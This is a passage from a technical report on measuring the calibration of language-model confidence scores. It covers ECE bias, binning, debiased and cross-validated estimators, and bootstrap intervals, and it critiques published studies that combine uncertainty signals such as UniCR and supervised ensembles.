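
A fitted combiner usually has a lower ECE than the raw signals that go into it, because fitting corrects overconfidence even when the extra signals add no information. In the 100-answer example from the beginning of the report, a combiner could use the model's raw confidence together with the document search:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
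| Raw confidence | 0.13 | 0.2205 |
| Raw confidence, recalibrated | 0 | 0.2020 |
| Combiner with the document search | 0 | 0.1820 |

Recalibration alone removes all of the calibration error and accounts for nearly half of the fall in the Brier score. The documents account for the remaining 0.020 of that fall. Comparing the combiner with the raw confidence therefore makes it look as if the documents removed the calibration error.

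### Matched baselines

In a fair test, each single signal's calibration map is fitted on all the labelled answers used to fit and recalibrate the combiner. The best single signal should also be chosen using those answers, because choosing it on the test set favours this baseline.

Both forecasts must also be for the same answers. A system that draws ten samples may replace its first answer with the most common one. If the first answer is right 60 percent of the time and the most common answer is right 68 percent of the time, ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02 even if the confidence is 0.70 throughout. The solution is to choose the answers first and then compute every confidence for those answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed each answer and its correctness label before they compared confidence scores. Any gain from better answers belongs in a separate accuracy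 figure.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecast

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Take 1,000 answers whose confidences and true probabilities of being right are all close to 0.8, and sort them by confidence into 15 bins of equal size. Each bin holds about 66.7 answers, so its share of right answers has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{66.7}}=0.049.$$

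For a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ standard deviations, which is 0.039 here. ECE averages these distances over the bins, so its expected value is also 0.039. With $N$ answers, $B$ equal bins and a true probability near $q$, the general formula is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2B\,q(1-q)}{\pi N}}.$$

With 10,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated forecast has a measured ECE of 0.012. Cutting an ECE of 0.05 by 10 percent lowers it by only 0.005. The perfectly calibrated forecast would need about 61,000 answers for its measured ECE to fall to 0.005.

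*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 predictions and 15 bins, the measured error was consistently large. The paper also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it shrinks the measured difference between a good forecast and a slightly worse one. If every confidence in the 1,000-answer example is 0.05 too high, the expected ECE is 0.058. If a better method then reduces the excess by 10 percent, to 0.045, the expected ECE falls by only 6 percent, to 0.0545.

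The bias can also make calibration appear to improve when it hasn't. It depends on $q(1-q)$, which is smaller near 0 and 1, so a forecast that separates right from wrong answers better tends to have a lower ECE even if its calibration is no better. In the earlier verifier example, a confidence of 0.8 for every answer became 0.943 for the 70 percent that passed and 0.467 for the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 such answers, with just enough variation in confidence to spread them over 15 equal bins. The expected ECE falls by 22 percent, from 0.039 to 0.031, even though both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

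A simulation can estimate this bias for any forecast. It keeps the confidences, draws each label at random with the confidence as the probability of "right", and computes ECE. A thousand repetitions show the range of ECE that perfect calibration would produce. Lane describes a more general version, called consistency resampling, which also resamples the confidences and can use any assumed calibration curve.

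### Sensitivity to the bins

Using fewer bins reduces the noise. In the 1,000-answer example, the expected ECE of the perfectly calibrated forecast is 0.032 with 10 bins and 0.055 with 30. But wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, the error computed from bin averages never exceeds the true calibration error. They also measured the calibration error of an image classifier on 25,000 images after Platt scaling. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose to at least twice that with finer bins. But sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so a rise in measured error doesn't by itself prove that errors were cancelling in the coarse bins.

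A forecast may also leave some equal-width bins empty. A calibration map with five distinct outputs fills at most five bins. If the 1,000 answers are spread evenly over those five and the true probabilities are near 0.8, the expected ECE under perfect calibration is 0.023, compared with 0.039 for a smooth map that fills all 15. This is one reason CalArena, by Berta and colleagues, warns that binned ECE favours calibration maps that themselves use bins.

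Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They tested this rule by using it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. It led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, compared with three for the usual 15-bin ECE. The rule assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. When it doesn't, the rule may stop at a single bin, which measures only the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

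The number of bins matters much less when the differences are large. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability in 20 combinations of model and question set, where the average difference in ECE was about 0.3. In eight of these combinations, the better signal changed with the prompt, whether they used 5 bins or 50.

### Debiased and smooth estimators

For the squared version of calibration error, a simple correction removes most of the bias. Meteorologists developed it, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning:

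$$\widehat{\mathrm{CE}^2}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates the squared gap that sampling noise alone would produce. In the 1,000-answer example, both the squared gap and the correction average 0.0024, so the estimate averages zero, though a single estimate can be negative. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than the number of bins itself.

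Ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, is harder to correct. Kumar and colleagues suggested treating the observed share of right answers in each bin as the true share, randomly drawing new sampling noise, and subtracting the resulting increase in ECE from the measured ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster. The correction is only partial. For the perfectly calibrated forecast, the new noise raises the expected ECE from 0.039 to 0.055, so the method subtracts 0.016 and leaves 0.023.

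Smooth estimators replace bins with a weighted average over answers with similar confidence. This avoids jumps at bin edges, but someone still has to choose the width of the average or a rule for setting it.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid both bins and the upward bias by testing a calibration map on answers that they did not use to fit it. They fit a map $\hat g$ on four fifths of the test answers and apply it to the remaining fifth, then repeat this until every answer has had a turn. For right-or-wrong forecasts, the estimate is

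$$\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}=\frac1N\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(p_i)-p_i\bigr)\,(y_i-p_i).$$

The map only determines whether each confidence is too low or too high, and the labels determine by how much. If the forecast is perfectly calibrated, the expected result is zero for any map. If it isn't, answers for which the map gives the wrong direction reduce the total, so the estimate tends to be too low.

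They tested 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 two-class models, using artificial labels drawn from a known calibration curve. Most estimators that fitted a curve to the same answers they scored overestimated the true error in 69 to 98 percent of the tests, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13 to 34 percent. The default version of V-ECE was significantly more accurate than smooth ECE but did not differ significantly in accuracy from ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins. Estimators with equal-sized bins were also better at ranking models by calibration, so they remain a reasonable choice if the report also gives the ECE expected under perfect calibration. Many of the tested models were already well calibrated, and none were language models.

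### Paired bootstrap intervals

Comparing two forecasts on the same answers can detect much smaller differences in ECE than measuring each on separate answers. In the example where one forecast's confidences are all 0.05 too high and the other's are all 0.045 too high, the difference in ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.014 when each forecast is measured on its own 1,000 answers, but about 0.001 when both are measured on the same 1,000 answers in the same bins. It is smaller on the same answers because chance variation in a bin's accuracy affects both forecasts almost equally. Using the same answers usually helps less when testing a combiner, because a combiner changes many confidences and moves answers to different bins.

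The paired bootstrap measures the remaining uncertainty. A program draws $N$ answers from the test set with replacement, scores both forecasts on the same draw, and records the difference. It repeats this many times (Kim and Kang used 10,000 draws), and the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. If the test set has several answers to each question, the program should draw questions instead and keep all the answers to each one together. CalArena draws whole datasets where there are enough of them, because results from different models on one dataset are not independent.

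The bootstrap works well for differences in the Brier score, which is a plain average over answers. It is less reliable for ECE, because each draw adds new noise to gaps that are already partly noise. For the perfectly calibrated forecast with 1,000 answers, the bootstrap values centre on about 0.055, and an interval built from them would almost never include the true value, zero. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error too rarely, especially when it is small. They derived an interval for the squared error that avoids this problem and includes zero when a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly have produced the estimate. Bootstrap intervals for a difference in ECE are also somewhat unreliable, because the added noise cancels only partly when the two forecasts differ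 in calibration or in how spread out their confidences are.

All of these intervals are computed with the fitted map or combiner held fixed. A different calibration set would have produced different weights, so a small gain needs to be checked on several random splits of the labelled answers, with both forecasts refitted each time.

### Post-hoc improvement

CalArena's main measure is post-hoc improvement, the fall in average loss on test data after recalibration. For a map $g$ and the Brier score, it is

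$$\Phi=\frac1N\sum_i\Bigl[(p_i-y_i)^2-\bigl(g(p_i)-y_i\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A positive value means that the map improved the forecast. Log loss can replace the Brier score, but Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because log loss can be infinite. Because a map on one score can't lower refinement error, any improvement beyond sampling noise must come from better calibration. If the map merges groups that should stay apart, the rise in refinement error counts against it. The three groups in the 100-answer example show what ECE misses:

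| Map | ECE afterwards | Post-hoc improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its own share right | 0 | 0.0185 |
| The two lower groups share one confidence | 0 | 0.0173 |
| Every answer gets 0.68 | 0 | 0.0029 |

The constant forecast gives up more than four fifths of the available improvement.

This measure can also be precise enough on a modest test set. In the verifier example, the combiner lowered the Brier score by 0.048. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the standard error of that fall is about 0.006, so the gain would be easy to detect.

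### Separating a combiner's two gains

A fall in the Brier score is harder to interpret for a combiner, because its extra information can lower refinement error as well. The fall from the recalibrated single signal (S) to the combiner (C) has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_S-\mathrm{Brier}_C=(\mathrm{Cal}_S-\mathrm{Cal}_C)+(\mathrm{Ref}_S-\mathrm{Ref}_C)$$

We can separate calibration error from refinement error by fitting one more calibration map to each final forecast, using cross-validation within the test set as in V-ECE. The resulting fall in the Brier score estimates calibration error, and the remaining score estimates refinement error. We use the extra maps only to measure the forecasts, and they are not part of either system.

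Suppose the single signal has a Brier score of 0.160, and the extra map doesn't improve it. The combiner scores 0.120, and the map lowers that to 0.112. The combiner's score is 0.040 better than the single signal's because refinement error fell by 0.048 while calibration error rose by 0.008. The combiner forecasts better even though it is worse calibrated, and recalibrating it would probably improve it further.

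The split between calibration and refinement error is less certain than their total. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, the default V-ECE recovered a median of only 37 percent of the true squared calibration error for two-class models, whose calibration errors were mostly small. The part it misses is counted as refinement error. Reporting AUROC as well therefore helps, because a strictly increasing calibration map can't change it. If both the estimated refinement error and AUROC improve, the extra signals have probably added information.

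### How the prompt changes measured confidence

Even with the answers and labels fixed, the wording of the prompt can change which signal looks better. Kim and Kang tested this on five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang computed the length-normalised token probability of the same answer after different introductory texts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

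| Score | Mean token probability | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the plain question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Token probability had almost the same average ECE after the plain question and the original prompt, but it was mostly too low after the plain question and mostly too high after the original prompt. Its AUROC was much higher after the original prompt, so the text also changed how token probability ranked the answers. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability after the plain question and a lower one after the original prompt. On each metric, the better signal changed between the two texts in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported.

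Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised AUROC to 0.722. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. The effect on AUROC was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options. The experiments did not include closed models or reasoning before the answer.

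The correctness rule also affected the comparison between the two signals, but only in some conditions. On three of the question sets, requiring an exact match with a reference answer lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. After the plain question, token probability was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence was above it, so the stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between them by 0.181. After the original prompt, both signals were above accuracy, so the difference changed by only 0.005.

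Recalibration doesn't remove the effect of the prompt. With isotonic regression fitted separately for each prompt, the Brier score was 0.196 after the plain question and 0.170 after the original prompt. Applying a calibration map fitted on one prompt to scores from the other made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations, by 0.12 to 0.15 on average. A combiner that uses token probabilities therefore needs the same prompt in fitting, testing and later use.

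Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the model's reply and had the model continue with a probability. For trivia questions, the model gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence on average than another accepted form. Across all the question sets, it gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. Comparisons between two ways of asking for confidence should therefore use identical answer text.

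### What to report

A claim that a combiner has reduced calibration error needs the following information:

- The number of labelled answers for fitting, recalibration and testing, and how the researchers split them.
- The rule for correctness, and whether both forecasts score exactly the same answers.
- The full prompt and sampling settings that produced the answers and each signal.
- Results for the best single signal, recalibrated on the same data as the combiner.
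- ECE with the number and type of bins, next to the ECE expected under perfect calibration.
- The difference in Brier score with a paired 95 percent interval, and how much it varies when the researchers refit both forecasts on new splits.
- Estimates of the calibration part and refinement error for both forecasts, with AUROC.

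## What experiments on combined signals have found

In *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) claim that combining signals lowers calibration error. Their system, UniCR, uses token probabilities, self-consistency, retrieved documents and verifiers. They report an ECE 7 to 12 percent lower than that of Dirichlet calibration or soft calibration objectives, and attribute the improvement to the extra signals, which those methods don't use.

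### How UniCR works

UniCR represents each answer with 8 to 32 numbers. Some come from the model alone, such as the length-normalised log-probability, the average token entropy, and the agreement among one, three or five samples. Others are scores for coverage, support and conflict, based on five retrieved passages. The rest are results from unit tests, calculators and format checkers, or from a small verifier model where no such tool exists.

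The combiner is usually a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and sometimes a small neural network. Training minimizes log loss plus $\alpha$ times a soft version of ECE, and also fits a temperature for the inputs that come from token probabilities. It stops when ECE on held-out answers no longer improves. The system then returns an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and refuses otherwise.

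These are the main results, most of them given only as relative changes:

| Comparison | Reported result for UniCR |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling of token scores | ECE 18–35% lower |
| Dirichlet calibration or soft objectives | ECE 7–12% lower |
| Thresholds on entropy or raw scores, question answering | AURC 12–25% lower |
| The same thresholds, code | AURC 9–18% lower |
| UniCR without self-consistency | AURC rises by 6–10% |
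| UniCR without test results, code | ECE rises, and the share of questions answered at a fixed error rate falls by 3–5 points |
| UniCR without token probabilities | ECE rises by about 0.01 |

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, measures how well a confidence selects which answers to return. Sort the $N$ answers from most to least confident, and let $y_{(i)}$ be the correctness label of the $i$-th. Then

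$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1-y_{(i)}\bigr).$$

The inner average is the error rate if the system returns only its $k$ most confident answers, and the outer one averages this over every $k$. A lower AURC is better. Like AUROC, AURC depends on the order of the confidences and not on their values, but unlike AUROC, it also depends on how many answers are wrong. If the order is random, AURC roughly equals the overall error rate.

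### How much of the gain comes from the extra signals

The first two rows of the table suggest that most of UniCR's advantage over temperature scaling doesn't require extra signals. If temperature scaling leaves an ECE of 0.100, the midpoints of the ranges put UniCR at 0.074 and Dirichlet calibration or a soft objective at about 0.081. A better map or loss would then account for 0.019 of the 0.026 reduction, leaving 0.007 for everything else in UniCR. This estimate is rough because the two ranges may average over different tasks.

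Even that remainder can't be credited to the signals alone, because UniCR also uses a different combiner and a different loss. UniCR has an advantage in a comparison on ECE because its loss includes ECE and its training stops based on ECE. A fair test would apply the same logistic regression and the same loss to token probabilities alone, then add the other signals. The gain is also small enough that sampling error could affect it, since measured ECE can fall by more than 12 percent from one perfectly calibrated forecast to another.

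Removing self-consistency raised ECE less than it raised AURC. Oehri and colleagues infer from this that self-consistency mostly improves the ranking of hard cases rather than overall calibration. In theory, a well-fitted combiner that loses a signal should show this pattern.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on ranking, because UniCR can also use its samples to choose the answer. Going from three samples to one may therefore change the answers as well as the confidences. If that raised the error rate from 30 to 32 percent, the AURC of even a random ranking would rise by about 7 percent, which is within the reported range. To measure the value of self-consistency as a signal, the experiment would have to keep the selected answers the same and remove only the agreement scores.

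The results on token probabilities are hard to compare with the rest because they are in absolute terms and the paper doesn't give UniCR's ECE. An increase of 0.01 is larger than UniCR's lead over Dirichlet calibration if its ECE is 0.07 or less, but would leave most of that lead if its ECE is 0.20.

### Signals that also serve as labels

In UniCR, some of the evidence for an answer also determines whether the answer counts as correct. For code, unit-test results are one of the signals, and unit tests also supply the correctness labels. The paper doesn't specify whether the same tests are used for both. If they were, removing the unit-test signal would probably have a much larger effect than the 3 to 5 points reported, so the overlap may be partial.

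The overlap is clearer for long answers. An entailment model compares each of an answer's $n$ claims with the retrieved passages and gives an entailment probability $e_j$. The label is

$$\tilde r=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{claim } j \text{ is not contradicted}].$$

The earlier example about Marie Curie shows this problem, because all three of its claims are true but its label is only 0.35. The claims' highest support scores are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.10, but the second claim counts as 0 because one passage contradicts it, so the label is (0.96 + 0 + 0.10)/3 = 0.35. The combiner's inputs include coverage, average support and the contradiction rate, which come from the same comparisons as the label. The combiner can therefore learn to predict 0.35 almost exactly and appear well calibrated, even though it is predicting the entailment model's output rather than whether the answer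 is true.

Two other details make the problem worse. For tasks with a definite right answer, the self-consistency signal can be the share of samples that match "a reference or a verifier", but a new question has no reference answer. For questions with several right answers, the label is the highest verifier score among the samples, and the combiner receives all of those scores as inputs, so it could recover the label by taking their maximum.

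### Other problems with the UniCR paper

Nobody could repeat the main comparison from the paper's description, which identifies the base models only as "open LLM backends" and gives no value for $\alpha$, the weight on ECE in the loss. The paper also contains no tables of results, and its references to tables are blank.

One of the formulas for refusal is also wrong as printed. It sets the threshold at

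$$\tau=1-\text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{1-c_i:y_i=0\}\bigr),$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $\alpha$ is now the tolerated rate of violations. With $\alpha=0.05$, 95 percent of the wrong answers in the calibration set have a confidence at or above this threshold, so the system would return nearly all of them. Using the $\alpha$ quantile instead would let through only 5 percent of wrong answers, but that still isn't the promised limit on the error rate among returned answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 25 wrong answers get through. If the system also returns 100 right ones, its error rate is 20 percent. The reported error rates of 4.8 to 5.3 percent, for a target of 5 percent, probably came from a different rule.

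The references also have faults. The TruthfulQA entry has an impossible preprint number, with 00 as the month. The introduction cites a study of Wi-Fi gesture recognition to support a statement about conformal risk control, a statistical method for limiting errors. Eight of the nine authors' contact addresses use placeholder domains. These problems don't disprove the results, but together with the missing tables they are a good reason to give the 7 to 12 percent figure very little weight. The basic design, a small regression on varied signals, is still sensible, and other experiments support parts of it with much better evidence.

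### Two samples and a stated confidence

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested a combination that needs no labelled answers. They used three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities. Each model answered each question ten times and stated its confidence each time. To test the effect of using fewer replies, the researchers repeatedly drew $K$ of the ten at random.

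The final answer is the most common one, with ties broken at random. Self-consistency $C$ is the share of replies that give this answer, and $S$ is the average stated confidence of those replies. The combined score is simply their average:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12 C+\tfrac12 S$$

At each budget, all three scores apply to the same answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

| Tasks | Samples | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Combined |
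|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| Other sciences | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples did better than either signal alone with eight. This saves a lot of computation for a model that may write thousands of words of reasoning before each answer. The same was true in 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions were law, GPQA Diamond and AIME, where one of the single signals with eight samples was slightly better.

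These results are much more favourable than Ding's small experiment, in which averaging the ranks of several signals did no better than self-consistency alone.

A large part of the gain from adding stated confidence to self-consistency probably comes from breaking ties. With two samples, self-consistency has only two values, 1 if the answers agree and 0.5 if they don't. Suppose the two samples agree on 90 percent of the questions where the final answer is right and on 50 percent of those where it is wrong. Self-consistency then ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 45 percent of the time, ranks it below 5 percent of the time, and ties them the other half of the time, for an AUROC of 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If stated confidence orders 73 percent of the tied pairs correctly, AUROC rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.815.

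Averaging the two signals works in nearly this way. Disagreement among the samples lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a drop of 0.5 in stated confidence would. An answer the samples disagree on can outrank one they agree on only if its stated confidence is more than 0.5 higher, which must be rare when most stated confidences are high. The score therefore sorts answers first by agreement and then by stated confidence.

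### How far the mathematics result depends on AIME

With two samples, combining the signals improved on stated confidence by 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in other sciences and 0.045 in the humanities. Del and colleagues conclude that the signals complement each other best in mathematics, the subject on which developers train reasoning models most heavily.

But the mathematics average weights three tasks equally, even though AIME has only 60 problems and the other two have more than 1,300 each.

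| Task | Questions | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.777 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.672 | 0.826 | 0.895 |

All figures are for two samples. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics is 0.051, close to the gains elsewhere. Stated confidence did poorly on AIME, and Del and colleagues found that a simpler prompt improved it substantially. Part of the large gain on AIME may therefore come from a weak baseline.

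The published margins of error also understate the uncertainty. They come from drawing different replies to the same questions, so they measure the effect of the model's randomness but not the effect of the choice of questions, which matters a lot when there are only 60.

Del and colleagues chose not to measure ECE or the Brier score, because neither signal is a probability of correctness. The combined score isn't one either. For example, when the two samples disagree and the chosen one has a stated confidence of 0.9, the combined score is 0.70. If the question has a single right answer, at most one of the two samples is right, and the system picks between them at random, so across such cases it is right at most half the time. The score ranks these answers sensibly but is at least 0.20 too high, and a calibration map would have to correct it.

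### Supervised combiners in 32 settings

A combiner fitted on labelled answers can correct such errors while it learns the weights. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested this with two Gemini 2.5 models and two GPT-4o models, all now old. The 32 combinations of model and dataset covered mathematics problems, factual questions, reading comprehension questions, programming problems, and paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms.

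The study used 19 signals for short answers. Six were based on the token probabilities of one answer, seven measured agreement with ten further samples, and four used both kinds of information. The last two were stated confidence and a self-check. The inputs included no retrieved evidence or outside verifier, so the study shows what can be gained from the model's own signals.

Chauhan and colleagues compared four combiners: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the last) and a weighted average. The weights were non-negative, added up to 1 and were chosen to maximise AUROC. For most datasets, the researchers fitted the combiners on 700 of 1,000 questions and tested them on the other 300, then repeated this for 25 random splits.

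The best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of the 32 settings. Both were chosen by their test results, which probably favours the single signal, because there were as many as 19 signals to choose from and only four combiners. Over the 20 settings with short answers, average AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.819. The gain ranged from slightly below zero to 0.066, and the largest was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems.

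Combining signals helps partly because it removes the need to know in advance which signal to trust. On OpenR1-Math, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.64 for GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the six token-probability signals reached between 0.80 and 0.84 for GPT-4o, but all six were at 0.54, barely better than chance, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fixed choice of signal will therefore sometimes be a bad one, whereas a fitted combiner can weight each signal to suit the model and task.

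The methods needed fairly few labelled answers. The weighted average stopped improving after 100 to 200, and logistic regression usually after 200 to 300, while the two tree methods needed 300 to 500. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best overall balance, but tree methods performed better on some tasks. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.80 for the weighted average. The self-check alone had 0.86, so neither simpler method improved on that single signal.

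### The same ranking with very different calibration

The results on SimpleQA separate ranking from calibration unusually clearly:

| Model | Share right | Best single signal, AUROC | Weighted average, AUROC / ECE | Logistic regression, AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.31 | 0.86 / 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.05 |
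| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.03 |

The weighted average and logistic regression ranked the answers equally well, but the ECE of the average was about five to fourteen times as high. Both used the same signals, so the difference comes from how each method turns them into a confidence score.

If every signal is around 0.7 and only 31 percent of the answers are right, no choice of weights that add up to 1 can bring the average down to 0.31. Logistic regression can lower all the confidences at once through its intercept. Platt scaling applied to the weighted average would probably remove most of the difference.

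Chauhan and colleagues report that the best combiner also had the lowest ECE in 29 of the 32 settings, and they present this as an advantage of combining signals. But they did not recalibrate the single signals. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of these signals, the probability that the sampled answers entail one another, had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.18. An increasing calibration map fitted on the same 700 answers would leave that AUROC unchanged and could bring the ECE close to the combiner's. The combiner's demonstrated advantage over this signal is then about 0.01 in AUROC.

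The combiners' lowest ECE values, mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, are close to what sampling noise alone would produce with about 300 test answers. These values show that the combiners are reasonably well calibrated, but they are too close together to show which is best.

### Combining signals without token probabilities

In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, a combiner limited to text, with no token probabilities, did better than the best single text-based signal in 19 of the 20 short-answer settings. A combiner with every signal had an AUROC 0.033 higher on average than the text-only one, slightly more than the average gain from combining signals at all. The difference was 0.117 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, mainly because the text-only combiner lost the self-check. These results are less favourable to text-only combiners than the paper's conclusion that they are nearly as effective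 as those with every signal.

The text-only combiner beat the best single signal of any kind in only 10 of the 20 settings and tied it in one. When a model's provider has withdrawn token probabilities, combining the remaining signals is worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably make up for the loss. Combining only signals based on token probabilities added even less. A combiner of the six that need just one answer beat the best of them in only 11 of 20 settings, probably because the six are nearly copies of one another.

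In this comparison, the best text-based signal on HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.828, but the best signal of any kind had only 0.818. These figures look inconsistent, because the best signal of any kind can't score lower than the best text-based signal on the same answers. The two tests probably covered slightly different answers, for example because some token probabilities were missing. Differences of about 0.01 between these groups are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

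Chauhan and colleagues also fitted combiners on one dataset and applied them to another of the same type. AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the transferred combiner still beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases. They measured only AUROC in this test, so we don't know how well calibrated the transferred combiners were. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 93 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 31 percent of the SimpleQA questions. A combiner fitted on HotpotQA has an average confidence of about 0.93 there, and its average confidence won't necessarily fall to 0.31 on SimpleQA, even if it ranks the answers well.

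The labels are a relative strength of this study. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers against references, and two people then graded 400 of them without seeing the model's grades. Its grades matched one person's 98.8 percent of the time and the other's 96.2 percent, while the two people agreed with each other 97.5 percent of the time. The match was about as close for Gemini's own answers as for GPT-4o's, so there was no sign that it favoured its own.

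### An earlier test of weighted averages

Two of the three authors, Bouchard and Chauhan, had already tested the weighted average on older models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method and a software package called UQLM. They had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, with 15 extra samples per question. The signals were agreement among the samples, verdicts from the same model and another model acting as judges, and, for Gemini only, token probabilities. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, they fitted the weights on about 800 graded answers and tested them on the other 200.

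With Gemini, the weighted average ranked first or second on AUROC for four of the six datasets. They also tuned the weights and a cutoff together to maximise F1 and compared the result with the best of the agreement signals:

| Dataset | Best agreement signal, F1 | Weighted average, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
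| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The average was clearly better on one dataset, GSM8K, and equal or slightly worse on most of the others. These results are weak evidence that combining signals beats using a good single one. But the best agreement signal differed between datasets, so the average has some value as a safe choice when it's unclear in advance which signal will work. The judges contributed little, though better models might judge more reliably. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for the best agreement signal.

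Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most of the individual signals outperformed it. Chauhan and colleagues found the opposite a year later. The earlier result is surprising because logistic regression can give every signal but one a weight of zero, so with 800 labelled answers it should rarely rank answers much worse than its best input does. Bouchard and Chauhan report the result only in a footnote, without settings or scores. Chauhan and colleagues describe how they chose their penalty and publish full results, so their study is the better guide. The earlier paper doesn't report ECE or the Brier score.

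### Gains in ranking and gains in calibration

Chauhan and colleagues found an average rise in AUROC from 0.79 to 0.82, which is useful but modest. To estimate the effect on the Brier score, suppose half the answers are right, the log-odds follow normal distributions with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The higher AUROC then lowers the Brier score from about 0.187 to 0.173. This reduction of 0.014 comes entirely from lower refinement error.

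Miscalibration can raise a Brier score by more than ten times as much as better ranking typically lowers it. The weighted average for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.42. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is never smaller than the square of the average gap, so the calibration part of its Brier score is at least about 0.42² = 0.18. A map with two parameters could remove most of this error without any new signal.

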